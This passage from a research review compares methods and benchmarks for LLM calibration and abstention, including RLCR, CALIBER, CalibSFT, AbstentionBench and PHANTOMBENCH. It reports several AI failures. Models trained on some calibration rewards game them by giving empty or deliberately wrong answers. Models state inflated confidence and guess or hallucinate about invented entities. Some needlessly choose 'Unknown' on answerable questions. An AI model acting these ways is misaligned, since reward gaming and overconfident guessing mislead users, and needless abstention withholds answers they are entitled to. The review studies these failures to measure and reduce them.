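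Steyvers and colleagues' nearest equivalent is the model trained on trivia and tested on math. Its accuracy fell from 21% to 6%, which looks like the harm that *Confidence is Not Universal* describes, but its calibration improved, with ECE falling from 0.75 to 0.38. That improvement is weak counterevidence, because the model had been so overconfident that almost any reduction in its stated confidence would have helped. Trivia also may not belong to the retrieval family here. Steyvers and colleagues removed the passages that come with TriviaQA, so the model had to recall the answers rather than copy them.

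Researchers disagree about whether one confidence number is enough. The three-subject model did well on math, exam questions and trivia while stating a single number, so one number can work for several kinds of task, at least when all of them were in the training data. *Confidence is Not Universal* argues that a single number fails across its two families. A direct test would train models on each family separately and on both together, with equal amounts of data, and compare one stated number with two on the same unseen tasks.

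Other recent work gives some support to each side. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no stable improvement from moving confidence predictors based on hidden states between factual recall, logic and mathematics, although they did transfer between similar datasets. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* reports good transfer from mathematics to factual questions, but a separately trained companion estimates the confidence. That transfer is also from reasoning to facts, while the clearest failure reported in *Confidence is Not Universal* is from facts to reasoning.

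*DualStake* (2026) supports asking for two numbers. It has research agents (models that search for information before answering) state one confidence in their evidence and another in their answer. The internal activity where the model states its confidence in the evidence contained more information about whether the answer was right. Altering that activity also changed the confidence in the answer more than altering the answer's last token did. A single stated confidence may therefore already depend partly on the model's confidence in its evidence.

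## Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, tested on new subjects

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model confidences to copy. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and confidences, a formula scores each response, and training makes the better-scoring responses more likely. The answers and confidences the model learns to give therefore depend on the formula. The usual formula for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the stated confidence.

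### Rewarding correctness alone

As with ordinary right-or-wrong grading, "I don't know" receives no reward and even a wild guess may receive one, so training favors guessing. The reward is also the same at any stated confidence, so training does not encourage the model to say when it is guessing.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA. Afterward, nearly all its stated confidences on HotpotQA were between 0.9 and 1.0, and its AUROC was 0.50, which is chance. Its ECE there still fell from 0.53 to 0.37, because accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and came closer to the inflated confidence. On six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. (The model never had to state a confidence during this training. The researchers got one by adding a sentence to its finished answer.)

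Later experiments had similar results. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B and a 30B model on mathematics, rewarding only correct answers, and ECE rose for both models on all three out-of-domain datasets. The largest rise was from 0.42 to 0.61, for the 7B model on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, average ECE over eight out-of-domain datasets rose from 0.47 to 0.52.

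### A reward for accuracy and calibration together

Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts the Brier score from the usual reward. With q for the stated confidence and y for the outcome (1 or 0),

reward = y − (q − y)²

At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. If p is the true probability that the answer is right, the expected reward is

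p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

In the last form, the term (q − p)² is 0 only when q = p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. It then earns p², which rises with p, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct earns 0.36, and one that is certain to be wrong earns 0.

Other calibration rewards can favor wrong answers. With the Brier score alone, an answer with probability p of being correct, given with confidence p, earns −p(1 − p) on average, while an answer sure to be wrong, given with confidence 0, earns the maximum reward of 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on that reward, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

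Log loss has the same problem even with the reward for correctness added. A right answer then earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one ln(1 − q), so an honest answer earns on average

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.5, the expected reward for an honest attempt under log loss is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, whereas a deliberately wrong answer at confidence 0 earns 0. An honest attempt earns more only when p exceeds about 0.65. Damani and colleagues showed this effect in a toy task where the model saw up to five random draws from five options and predicted the next. The model trained with log loss gave an invalid answer nearly every time, while the one trained with RLCR was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02.

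On HotpotQA, though, training with log loss caused no such collapse. Accuracy was 59.5%, against 62.1% for RLCR, and out-of-domain ECE was the same. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that models do sometimes exploit such rewards on practical datasets by answering some questions wrongly on purpose. They also show that the Brier score becomes exploitable if it counts for more than the reward for correctness.

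Their theory also relates RLCR to BAS, Wu and colleagues' average payoff over users with different answering thresholds. BAS weights every threshold t equally. RLCR's reward is the same average with each threshold weighted by 2(1 − t), so a user with a threshold of 0.1 counts nine times as much as one with a threshold of 0.9. Tan and colleagues place the equal weighting at the underconfident end of their range of training rewards.

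### From HotpotQA to six other datasets

HotpotQA questions come with paragraphs to read. In two thirds of their 20,000 training questions, Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so that the model would often lack evidence. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and how confident it was. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B as a classifier to judge the answers of the model rewarded only for correctness.

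| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy / AUROC / ECE | Six new datasets: accuracy / AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% / 0.54 / 0.53 | 53.3% / 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% / 0.50 / 0.37 | 53.9% / 0.50 / 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% / 0.66 / 0.07 | 53.9% / 0.58 / 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% / 0.69 / 0.03 | 56.2% / 0.68 / 0.21 |

RLCR's AUROC is almost as high on the new datasets as on HotpotQA, but its ECE is seven times as large. Its AUROC of 0.68 on the new datasets is much better evidence that something carried over than the fall in ECE from 0.46 to 0.21. A model with RLCR's accuracy that always stated 62% confidence, the share of HotpotQA questions RLCR answered correctly, would have averaged an ECE of 0.24 on the new datasets, but its AUROC would have been 0.50.

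The averages also hide large differences between datasets, as these ECE figures show.

| Test | RLCR accuracy | Before training | Correctness only | Classifier | RLCR | RLCR's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
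| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.60 |

RLCR was very well calibrated on TriviaQA, where its accuracy was close to that on HotpotQA. It was underconfident on the easy CommonsenseQA and overconfident on SimpleQA. Its ECE figures imply an average confidence of at least 61% on CommonsenseQA and at most 46% on SimpleQA. It lowered its confidence on the harder SimpleQA questions, but by much less than the 79-point difference in accuracy between the two datasets.

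The model trained only on correctness appears better calibrated than the RLCR model on CommonsenseQA because it stated 85% to 100% confidence on everything and happened to be right about 90% of the time on that dataset. The classifier's results depend on how it was trained. A version trained on squared error had an ECE of 0.06 on SimpleQA but 0.63 on GSM8K, where its probabilities were far too low.

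On a SimpleQA question about who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, the correctness-only model named the wrong scientist with 100% confidence. The RLCR model was also wrong, but it wrote in its analysis that the person it had named was not well known in oceanography, and it gave a confidence of 25%.

Two other starting models gave similar out-of-domain results. With OLMo-2-7B, ECE was 0.20 for RLCR and 0.48 for correctness-only training; with Qwen3-8B, it was 0.17 for RLCR and 0.29 for correctness-only training.

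Damani and colleagues caution that out-of-domain error often remains high in absolute terms. They also sampled several answers to each question and added up the average confidence in each different answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 1, but on new datasets it often did.

### Training on mathematics instead

Damani and colleagues also used RLCR to train a model on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. Its ECE on mathematics was 0.10, compared with 0.26 after correctness-only training. Its ECE averaged 0.25 across five other datasets, compared with 0.49 after correctness-only training, 0.45 before any training and 0.27 for the better of two classifiers. The RLCR model's ECE was 0.10 on both TriviaQA and GPQA, 0.18 on HotpotQA, 0.34 on CommonsenseQA and 0.54 on SimpleQA.

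The ability to rank answers by confidence transferred less well from mathematics than from HotpotQA. The HotpotQA-trained model had the higher AUROC on three of the four datasets that were new to both models, by 0.06 to 0.11. It even had a higher AUROC than the mathematics-trained model on MATH-500 (0.72 versus 0.67) and GSM8K (0.74 versus 0.63), though the two models differed in accuracy. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim in *Confidence is Not Universal* that training on retrieval doesn't transfer to reasoning, unless HotpotQA counts as reasoning because its questions require combining facts.

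The math-trained model's analyses were mostly generic. To improve them, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. This warm-up raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78 and lowered out-of-domain ECE from 0.25 to 0.18, but out-of-domain accuracy fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

The model had forgotten less than that suggests, because it often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote an unrelated number in the space for the answer. Telling it in the prompt not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%. But ECE rose to 0.21 and AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.62, perhaps because the remaining mistakes were harder to spot than a random number given as the answer to a trivia question.

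### Why it might transfer better than a classifier

Damani and colleagues offer three possible reasons why RLCR transferred better than the alternatives. Writing about uncertainty may help the model reflect. The model has to keep adjusting its confidence as its accuracy improves during training, which may make what it learns more robust. The same model produces both the answer and the confidence, so it can base its confidence on whatever it computed while solving the problem.

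They tested only the first directly. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its out-of-domain ECE from 0.21 to 0.26, and asking the correctness-only model for an analysis lowered its ECE from 0.46 to 0.39. So the analysis helps, but the reward matters more. This test removed the analysis only when the model answered, not during training, so it doesn't show what a model would learn if it never wrote one. (They also trained classifiers on the written responses. The analyses helped classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters but not one with 7 billion, which could apparently get the same information from the solution.)

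Another of their comparisons is relevant to the second reason. They took the finished correctness-only model and trained only its analysis and confidence with the Brier score, so its accuracy stayed nearly fixed. Its out-of-domain AUROC was 0.57, well below RLCR's 0.68. This fits the idea that learning confidence while accuracy improves helps, but the finished model may also have been a poor starting point. An experiment in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* is evidence against that idea. A method that trained confidence only after accuracy training had ended had a similar out-of-domain AUROC to RLCR (0.70 versus 0.69) and a lower ECE (0.24 versus 0.31).

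The third reason has the least support. The separate classifier transferred worse than RLCR, but it also learned by a different method and wrote no analysis. A linear probe used the correctness-only model's final-layer activity directly, yet its out-of-domain AUROC was only 0.53.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

RLCR asks for one confidence, after the answer. Finlay and colleagues ask for two. Before reasoning, the model can only judge how likely it is to solve a problem of this kind, so the target for that confidence is the share of right answers among several attempts at the question. After answering, it can judge the particular solution, so the target is whether this answer was right. With r for that share,

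reward = y + [1 − (q_before − r)²] + [1 − (q_after − y)²]

plus a point for following the required format. The researchers trained both models on mathematics problems with numerical answers and reran the other methods under the same conditions. The table gives ECE then AUROC, using the confidence stated after the answer.

| Model and test | Correctness only | RLCR | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 0.21 / 0.50 | 0.09 / 0.75 | 0.03 / 0.81 |
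| 7B, GPQA | 0.61 / 0.50 | 0.15 / 0.60 | 0.09 / 0.59 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.32 / 0.67 | 0.16 / 0.81 | 0.08 / 0.81 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 0.79 / 0.63 | 0.55 / 0.66 | 0.30 / 0.67 |
| 30B, mathematics | 0.16 / 0.53 | 0.03 / 0.81 | 0.02 / 0.80 |
| 30B, GPQA | 0.40 / 0.50 | 0.13 / 0.62 | 0.03 / 0.73 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 0.42 / 0.51 | 0.14 / 0.81 | 0.11 / 0.86 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 0.94 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.67 | 0.40 / 0.67 |

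CALIBER had the lowest ECE on GPQA and TriviaQA at both sizes. For the 7B model, its out-of-domain advantage over RLCR was almost entirely in the level of confidence, since the AUROC figures are nearly equal. For the 30B model, its confidence also ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more reliably. But RLCR's accuracy on GPQA fell to 42.8% at that size, compared with 59.9% after correctness-only training. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes the best possible policy and not what training will find.

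Finlay and colleagues treat SimpleQA separately because every method answered only about 5% of its questions correctly. At that accuracy, AUROC depends on few correct answers, and ECE mostly measures how low the average confidence is. For the 30B model, one rival method had a lower ECE than CALIBER (0.37), but its AUROC was 0.60.

The most useful comparison is between CALIBER and a version with its two targets swapped. On mathematics, the 7B models had similar ECE, 0.028 for CALIBER and 0.024 for the swapped version. On the new datasets, swapping raised ECE in all six cases, including from 0.03 to 0.14 for the 30B model on GPQA. Testing the 7B model only on mathematics would therefore have given no reason to prefer CALIBER. The researchers suggest that the first confidence reflects subject, format and difficulty, so the second can reflect the quality of the solution, but they haven't tested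 this.

Results were poor when the model was asked for its confidence only before it reasoned. The 30B model trained that way had an ECE of 0.02 on mathematics but an AUROC of 0.51, so it was stating nearly the same confidence for everything. On SimpleQA its ECE was 0.76.

### Confidences the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes, so a model that never states 30% confidence can't learn that 30% would have received a higher reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* examined three open models on mathematics before any such training and found that fewer than 5% of their stated confidences were below 0.5. The confidences for wrong answers clustered on the same few high numbers as those for right answers.

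The paper makes this precise for a model that picks one of a fixed list of confidences. Let πᵢ be the probability of picking confidence i, uᵢ its expected reward and J the average reward. Training then changes the model's score for that confidence in proportion to

πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states a confidence of 0.95 in 99% of its attempts and 0.30 in the other 1%. The push toward 0.30 is about 0.004. If the model split its attempts evenly between the two numbers, the push would be about 0.106, roughly 25 times as strong.

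Eight attempts at a question produced fewer than 5.3 different confidence values on average. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39 points lower on one set of mathematics problems than on another, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports similar clustering on programming tasks, both after RLCR and after the method of *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), which applies the rewards for correctness and calibration to separate parts of the response.

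Damani and colleagues, by contrast, found that their RLCR model used the whole range from 0 to 1. The starting model may explain the difference, since they began with a version of Qwen2.5-7B not trained to follow instructions. When they used Qwen3-8B, ECE on HotpotQA fell only to 0.23, instead of 0.03.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each mathematics question and set the target confidence for each answer halfway between the model's success rate on the question and that answer's own correctness (1 or 0). They used equal numbers of examples for every target from 0 to 1, so that training would cover the whole range. The results for Qwen3-8B are below, with AUROC followed by ECE.

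| Training | Eight mathematics datasets | Eight other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 / 0.34 | 0.66 / 0.47 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.80 / 0.14 | 0.61 / 0.25 |
| RLCR alone | 0.82 / 0.14 | 0.69 / 0.31 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.86 / 0.09 | 0.71 / 0.18 |

Outside mathematics, supervised training alone nearly halved ECE but made the ranking of answers worse than before training. Reinforcement learning improved the ranking, even without CalibSFT. This is some of the clearest evidence that the two kinds of training transfer differently to new subjects, although it comes from one model and one training subject.

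Starting reinforcement learning from CalibSFT lowered average out-of-domain ECE for all five methods in the study, and repeat runs of two of them gave similar results. The improvement in ranking was less general. For RLCR, most of the out-of-domain gain in AUROC came from DROP, a dataset that requires arithmetic and counting over a passage. AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.74 on DROP but hardly changed on TriviaQA, PopQA and HotpotQA. After both stages of training, ECE was still 0.32 on PopQA and 0.36 on WebQuestions, two sets of factual questions that the model got right less than 25% of the time.

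## How willingness to abstain varies with the type of question

Models sometimes abstain without special training, but a model that abstains when it should on trivia may not do so on medical questions, or even on other kinds of trivia.

Some questions have an answer that the model hasn't learned, such as who won an obscure prize. Others have no right answer because they rest on a false premise, leave out a necessary detail or concern something invented. Detecting a missing detail depends more on careful reading than on self-knowledge. An invented name is harder to detect because nothing in the question looks wrong. The model can only detect that the name is unfamiliar, as it would have to with a rare real name.

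### Six reasons to abstain

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly, along with answerable ones for comparison. It sorts the questions by the reason for abstaining. The table gives recall for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Recall is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained.

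| Reason to abstain | Example | Datasets | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics | BIG-Bench Known Unknowns, parts of CoCoNot and KUQ | 79% |
| False premise | When George Orwell wrote *Tom Sawyer* | FalseQA, (QA)², parts of CoCoNot and KUQ | 53% |
| Out-of-date knowledge | The current audience score of a TV series | FreshQA, part of CoCoNot | 95% |
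| Matter of opinion | Who is the most innovative living inventor | MoralChoice, parts of CoCoNot and KUQ | 73% |
| Missing context | How many bolts "it" takes | ALCUNA, BBQ, BIG-Bench Disambiguate, MediQ, MuSiQue, QASPER, SQuAD 2.0, WorldSense, UMWP, altered GSM8K, GPQA and MMLU | 69% |
| Unclear question | When "we" last missed a tournament | SituatedQA, parts of CoCoNot and KUQ | 82% |

(The 95% is shaky. On a sample of 100 questions per dataset, it was 74%.)

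Llama 3.1 8B also judged every model's responses. It counted "I don't know" as an abstention, along with requests for details, corrections of the premise and answers with enough caveats. Its judgments were correct 88% of the time on a test sample that the researchers had labeled by hand. However, its instructions included the correct label for each question, which indicated whether the model should have abstained. This may have biased its judgments in the models' favor in borderline cases, which would make their recall look higher and their rate of needless abstention look lower than they were.

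Recall varied far more between datasets than between models. It ranged from nearly perfect on BIG-Bench Known Unknowns to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with the patient's details removed. Nine of the ten models in the main comparison averaged between 63% and 71%. Qwen2.5 32B had the highest average, followed by GPT-4o, but no model led on every dataset. OpenAI's o1, for example, beat GPT-4o on two sets of false-premise questions but had a lower average.

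Model size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 averaged 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. Greater accuracy didn't reliably help either. Models that solved more of the solvable GSM8K problems also abstained more on the unsolvable ones, but on FreshQA the more accurate models abstained less.

Kirichenko and colleagues report no correlations between the six categories, so the benchmark doesn't show how well a model's rank in one predicts its rank in another. The closest evidence comes from Tülu 3, a version of Llama whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The stages that taught it to follow instructions and to match human preferences raised recall in most categories but lowered it on missing context. If abstention were a single habit, one would expect the categories to move together. (Part of Tülu's training data came from CoCoNot,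 so some of the gains may reflect familiar questions.)

Answer format may affect how often a model abstains, even within a category of question. With the context removed, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 91% of GSM8K problems, which are open-ended, compared with 70% of MMLU mathematics questions and 53% of GPQA science questions, which list options, as MediQ does. A list of four answers suggests that one of them is right, which may discourage abstention, though the sets also differ in subject and difficulty.

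### After reasoning training

The largest differences between related models came from training them to reason at length. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from, shown in the first two rows of the table. The last two rows show a stage of Tülu's training that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and other tasks that a program can check. All figures are averages over the benchmark.

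| Before → after | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek R1 Distill | 78% → 81% | 66% → 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B → s1.1 | 75% → 80% | 71% → 43% |
| Tülu 3 8B, correctness reward | 74% → 75% | 53% → 51% |
| Tülu 3 70B, correctness reward | 79% → 79% | 67% → 66% |

The paper reports an average loss of 24%, which is the mean of drops of 20 and 28 percentage points. The two models lost 30% and 39% of their original recall. They also got worse on the unsolvable mathematics and science questions, although reasoning training concentrates on these subjects.

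Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the losses come from rewarding correct answers while giving no credit for abstaining. This is plausible, and a similar reward makes models overstate their confidence. But the Tülu rows isolate such a reward, and it lowered abstention by only one or two points on average. The much larger losses may come more from learning to write long chains of reasoning that always end in an answer. The test procedure may also have contributed. For s1.1, the researchers inserted "Final Answer" after the reasoning, which does little to encourage a reply of "I don't know".

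The models' reasoning often identified the problem with a question. When a question about a sliding ladder omitted the ladder's length, s1.1's reasoning mentioned the omission, tried several guesses and settled on one of the listed answers. When the question was how many bolts "it" takes, s1.1 interpreted "it" as the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000. When the judge was given the reasoning along with the answer, it counted more abstentions, but also more on questions the models should have answered.

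Allowing s1.1 to reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention recall stayed flat on GSM8K and fell on UMWP, another set of word problems. o1 showed a different pattern on GPQA, where it abstained on 63% of the unanswerable questions at low effort, 78% at the default setting and 60% at high effort. Its overall recall was 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%. A system prompt that listed situations in which to abstain raised recall for both reasoning and ordinary models without causing much needless abstention, so part of the failure comes from how models interpret the task.

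### Invented names and rare ones

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, kept the reason for abstaining the same and varied the field. They built more than 62,000 names of things that don't exist by recombining pieces of real names, such as medical terms, legal terms and names of festivals. They discarded any name that appeared in a text collection of 2.3 trillion tokens. The remaining names include "pericline circuit" and "Delta Air train crash". They asked models whether each thing exists, what it is, when it began or happened, and where. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the replies, and any reply that wasn't an abstention counted as a hallucination.

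That rule is sometimes harsh. For example, the invented term "levamisole dermatitis" combines a real drug with a real skin condition, so a sensible guess at its meaning isn't obviously an error. Still, all the models were tested on the same names, so comparisons between them are fairer than the absolute rates. The table gives hallucination rates for six models in six of the 17 fields, averaged over the four kinds of question.

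| Model | Medicine | Science | Law | Festivals | Elections | Historical events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 6% | 6% | 10% | 20% | 8% | 13% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8% | 6% | 10% | 17% | 5% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 13% | 19% | 2% | 4% | 9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13% | 12% | 21% | 14% | 12% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | 42% | 39% | 42% | 50% | 19% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 67% | 73% | 70% | 89% | 57% | 77% |

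Gemma 3 had the highest rate and Mistral the second highest in all 17 fields, so testing only on medical terms would have been enough to identify the two worst models. This is the best evidence here that abstention carries over between subjects when the reason for it stays the same. However, the order of the other four models on medicine is almost reversed on festivals, where Llama did much better than either Qwen model.

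Changing the question about the same invented terms can reverse the models' ranking even more sharply. When asked whether a term exists, GPT-OSS-20B at its low reasoning setting hallucinated 4% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 14%. When asked where the term came from, GPT-OSS hallucinated 73% of the time and Llama 4%. The question about origins presupposes that the term is real, and GPT-OSS usually answered as if it were. Testing only whether models recognize that a term doesn't exist would have led to choosing the wrong model for most ordinary use.

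Neither larger size nor specialist training reliably reduced hallucination. Within the Qwen 3 family, hallucination rates mostly fell up to 14 billion parameters and then rose at 32 billion. When asked what an invented term means, Llama hallucinated 26% of the time at 8 billion parameters and 51% at 70 billion. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, had a rate of 47% on medical terms, compared with 90% for the original. But BioMistral did worse than the Mistral model it came from (76% against 67%), and a legal version of Mistral did much worse on legal terms (90% against 64%).

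Jung and Gonen also found high rates for reasoning models but did not compare these models with the ones they were built from. More reasoning seemed to help GPT-OSS, whose rate on the question of where a term came from fell from 73% at the low reasoning setting to 44% at the medium one. However, these figures count only replies that reached a final answer before the length limit. Nearly all replies did so at the low setting, but only a quarter did at the medium one. If the model is more likely to finish when it quickly recognizes an invented term, excluding unfinished replies could explain the entire improvement.

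Jung and Gonen claim more broadly that behavior on invented concepts can stand in for behavior on rare real ones. To test this, they took real concepts from the same sources, calling a concept rare if it appeared at most 15 times in the text collection and common if it appeared at least 500 times. They compared abstention rates for eight models, four kinds of question and two groups of concepts (terms and named entities). Across these 64 combinations, the rate on invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with the rate on rare ones and at 0.322 with the rate on common ones.

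This is decent evidence that models treat invented and rare names alike, but much of the correlation could arise without models recognizing gaps in their knowledge. Some models abstain more than others on everything. The three that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on common ones. Some questions also get more abstentions whatever the concept. Both differences would produce a correlation even if no model could tell a familiar name from an unfamiliar one. But they should also have raised the correlation for common concepts, so they probably don't fully explain the one between invented and rare names. A stricter test would hold the model and question fixed and check whether fields with more abstention on invented names also have more on rare ones.

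The transfer is also narrow. The invented and rare concepts came from the same kinds of source, and the questions about them were worded the same way. The test excluded law because no real legal term was rare enough. Jung and Gonen didn't grade the models' answers about rare concepts, so some answers may have been right and some abstentions unnecessary.

Abstentions can also contain false information. Jung and Gonen checked 64 by hand, and 11 contained false claims about something related. For example, Qwen 3 8B correctly flagged the Delta Air train crash as doubtful, but then described a different incident that Jung and Gonen marked as made up.

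### An added "Unknown" option

A model can err by failing to abstain or by abstaining on a question it could have answered. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, looked for the second error by adding "Unknown" to the listed answers of questions that all had a right answer. FLD and FOLIO are logic puzzles in which the model decides whether a conclusion is true or false given some premises. The other four sets have four options per question. Each cell gives accuracy without the "Unknown" option, then how often the model chose "Unknown" when it was offered.

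| Question set | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4-nano | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLD (true/false logic) | 78.4% / 42.4% | 61.9% / 69.4% | 76.5% / 38.6% |
| FOLIO (true/false logic) | 87.0% / 19.4% | 84.2% / 22.2% | 88.0% / 15.4% |
| LogiQA (four-option logic) | 73.4% / 3.6% | 50.6% / 5.6% | 69.7% / 7.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 89.2% / 1.4% | 76.1% / 2.4% | 90.1% / 1.8% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 94.2% / 0.6% | 82.8% / 2.5% | 97.1% / 1.0% |
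| ARC (school science) | 98.4% / 0.2% | 93.8% / 1.0% | 98.8% / 0.2% |

How often a model chooses "Unknown" doesn't reliably track its uncertainty. On the four-option sets, the rate generally falls as accuracy rises, as expected if it measured uncertainty. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose "Unknown" nearly twelve times as often on FLD as on LogiQA, even though it was more accurate on FLD. GPT-5.4-nano chose "Unknown" on only 5.6% of LogiQA questions, though it got about half of them wrong. A model that often chooses "Unknown" on logic puzzles therefore won't necessarily be cautious in medicine, and one that almost never chooses it may still be unsure of its answers.

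Ling and colleagues tested several explanations for the high rates on FLD and FOLIO. Relabeling the answers as A, B and C or moving "Unknown" to another position changed little. Even replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" lowered the rate by at most 6.2 points, and one reply explicitly used "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. They conclude that instruction training teaches models to imitate the form of abstention, and that the presence of an extra option is enough to trigger it.

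Part of this may have a less damning explanation. FLD and FOLIO have a third correct label, "Unknown", for conclusions that the premises neither prove nor disprove. A model that fails to find a proof may conclude that there isn't one and choose whichever answer is left. That would be a mistake about the puzzle, not a claim about the model's own knowledge. This explanation is consistent with the findings that models attributed 94.6% to 100% of these abstentions to the question and abstained more on puzzles with longer proofs. The models also chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of the puzzles where it was correct, compared with 34.5% of those where it wasn't.

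Ling and colleagues also took the option away and asked the abandoned questions again. The models got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. Suppose a model either knows the answer or flips a coin, and let k be the share it knows. Then

k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.66, so k ≈ 0.32

On this estimate, the model withheld an answer it had in about a third of the abstentions and would have been guessing in the rest. Its written reasoning doesn't add much. An automatic reader found that the reasoning pointed to the right answer in 40.6% of the abstentions and to the opposite answer in 37.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

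Instruction training seems to contribute to needless abstention on these puzzles. In the smaller Gemma 4 models, the versions trained to follow instructions chose "Unknown" more often than the base versions, but this gap nearly disappeared in the two largest models. Larger size therefore helps reduce needless abstention here, though in AbstentionBench it did little to help models abstain when they should.

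The prompt can affect abstention even on four-option questions. In an experiment by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, GPT-4o abstained on more than half of these questions after a warning that some might have no correct answer. An abstention rate therefore depends on the instructions and answer format as well as the model.

### Guessing about facts the model doesn't know

Most of these tests use questions with no answer, or with an answer the model could work out. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, instead measured what models do about ordinary facts they don't know. According to Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking firm that runs the test, it has 6,000 questions in six fields, which a language model generated from academic and industry sources. Its hallucination rate is

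wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

so it is the share of the questions a model failed to get right on which it gave a wrong answer.

At launch, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64% respectively. Claude 4.5 Haiku was right only 16% of the time, but its hallucination rate was 26%. Jackson and colleagues call it more reliable than models of similar accuracy, which is fair, but someone reading its answers wouldn't notice much benefit over GPT-5. GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 0.61 × 0.81, or 49%, of all questions, and Haiku to 0.84 × 0.26, or 22%. Leaving out partial answers, 56% of GPT-5's answers were wrong and 58% of Haiku's. Haiku was less accurate overall, so it had to abstain far more often to reach about the same share of wrong answers.

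A model's tendency to guess is at least partly separate from its knowledge. The Decoder, a news site, reports that accuracy on the test rose strongly with model size while the hallucination rate did not. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed the high overall scores of Anthropic's models to less guessing, and those of OpenAI's and xAI's models to greater knowledge.

The comparison between fields instead uses the Omniscience Index, which is roughly the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. A model's standing on this index varies by field, but the index can't show whether the models that guess least about law also guess least about health, because models that guess at very different rates can have the same score. For example, a model that gets 50% of the law questions right and 30% wrong, and abstains on the rest, has an index of 20 and a hallucination rate of 60%. A model that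 gets 25% right and 5% wrong also has an index of 20, but its hallucination rate is 7%.

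## Training models to abstain, tested on new subjects

Training can teach a model to write "I don't know" where it would otherwise have guessed. This lowers the share of all questions that it answers wrongly, but that proves little, because a model that declines every question makes no mistakes. On a new subject, a trained model may still pick out the questions it would get wrong, or it may only decline more often. Telling these apart requires measuring both coverage (the share of questions it answers) and risk (the share of those answers that are wrong). Declining questions at random would lower coverage without changing risk.

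### Fine-tuning on the questions a model misses

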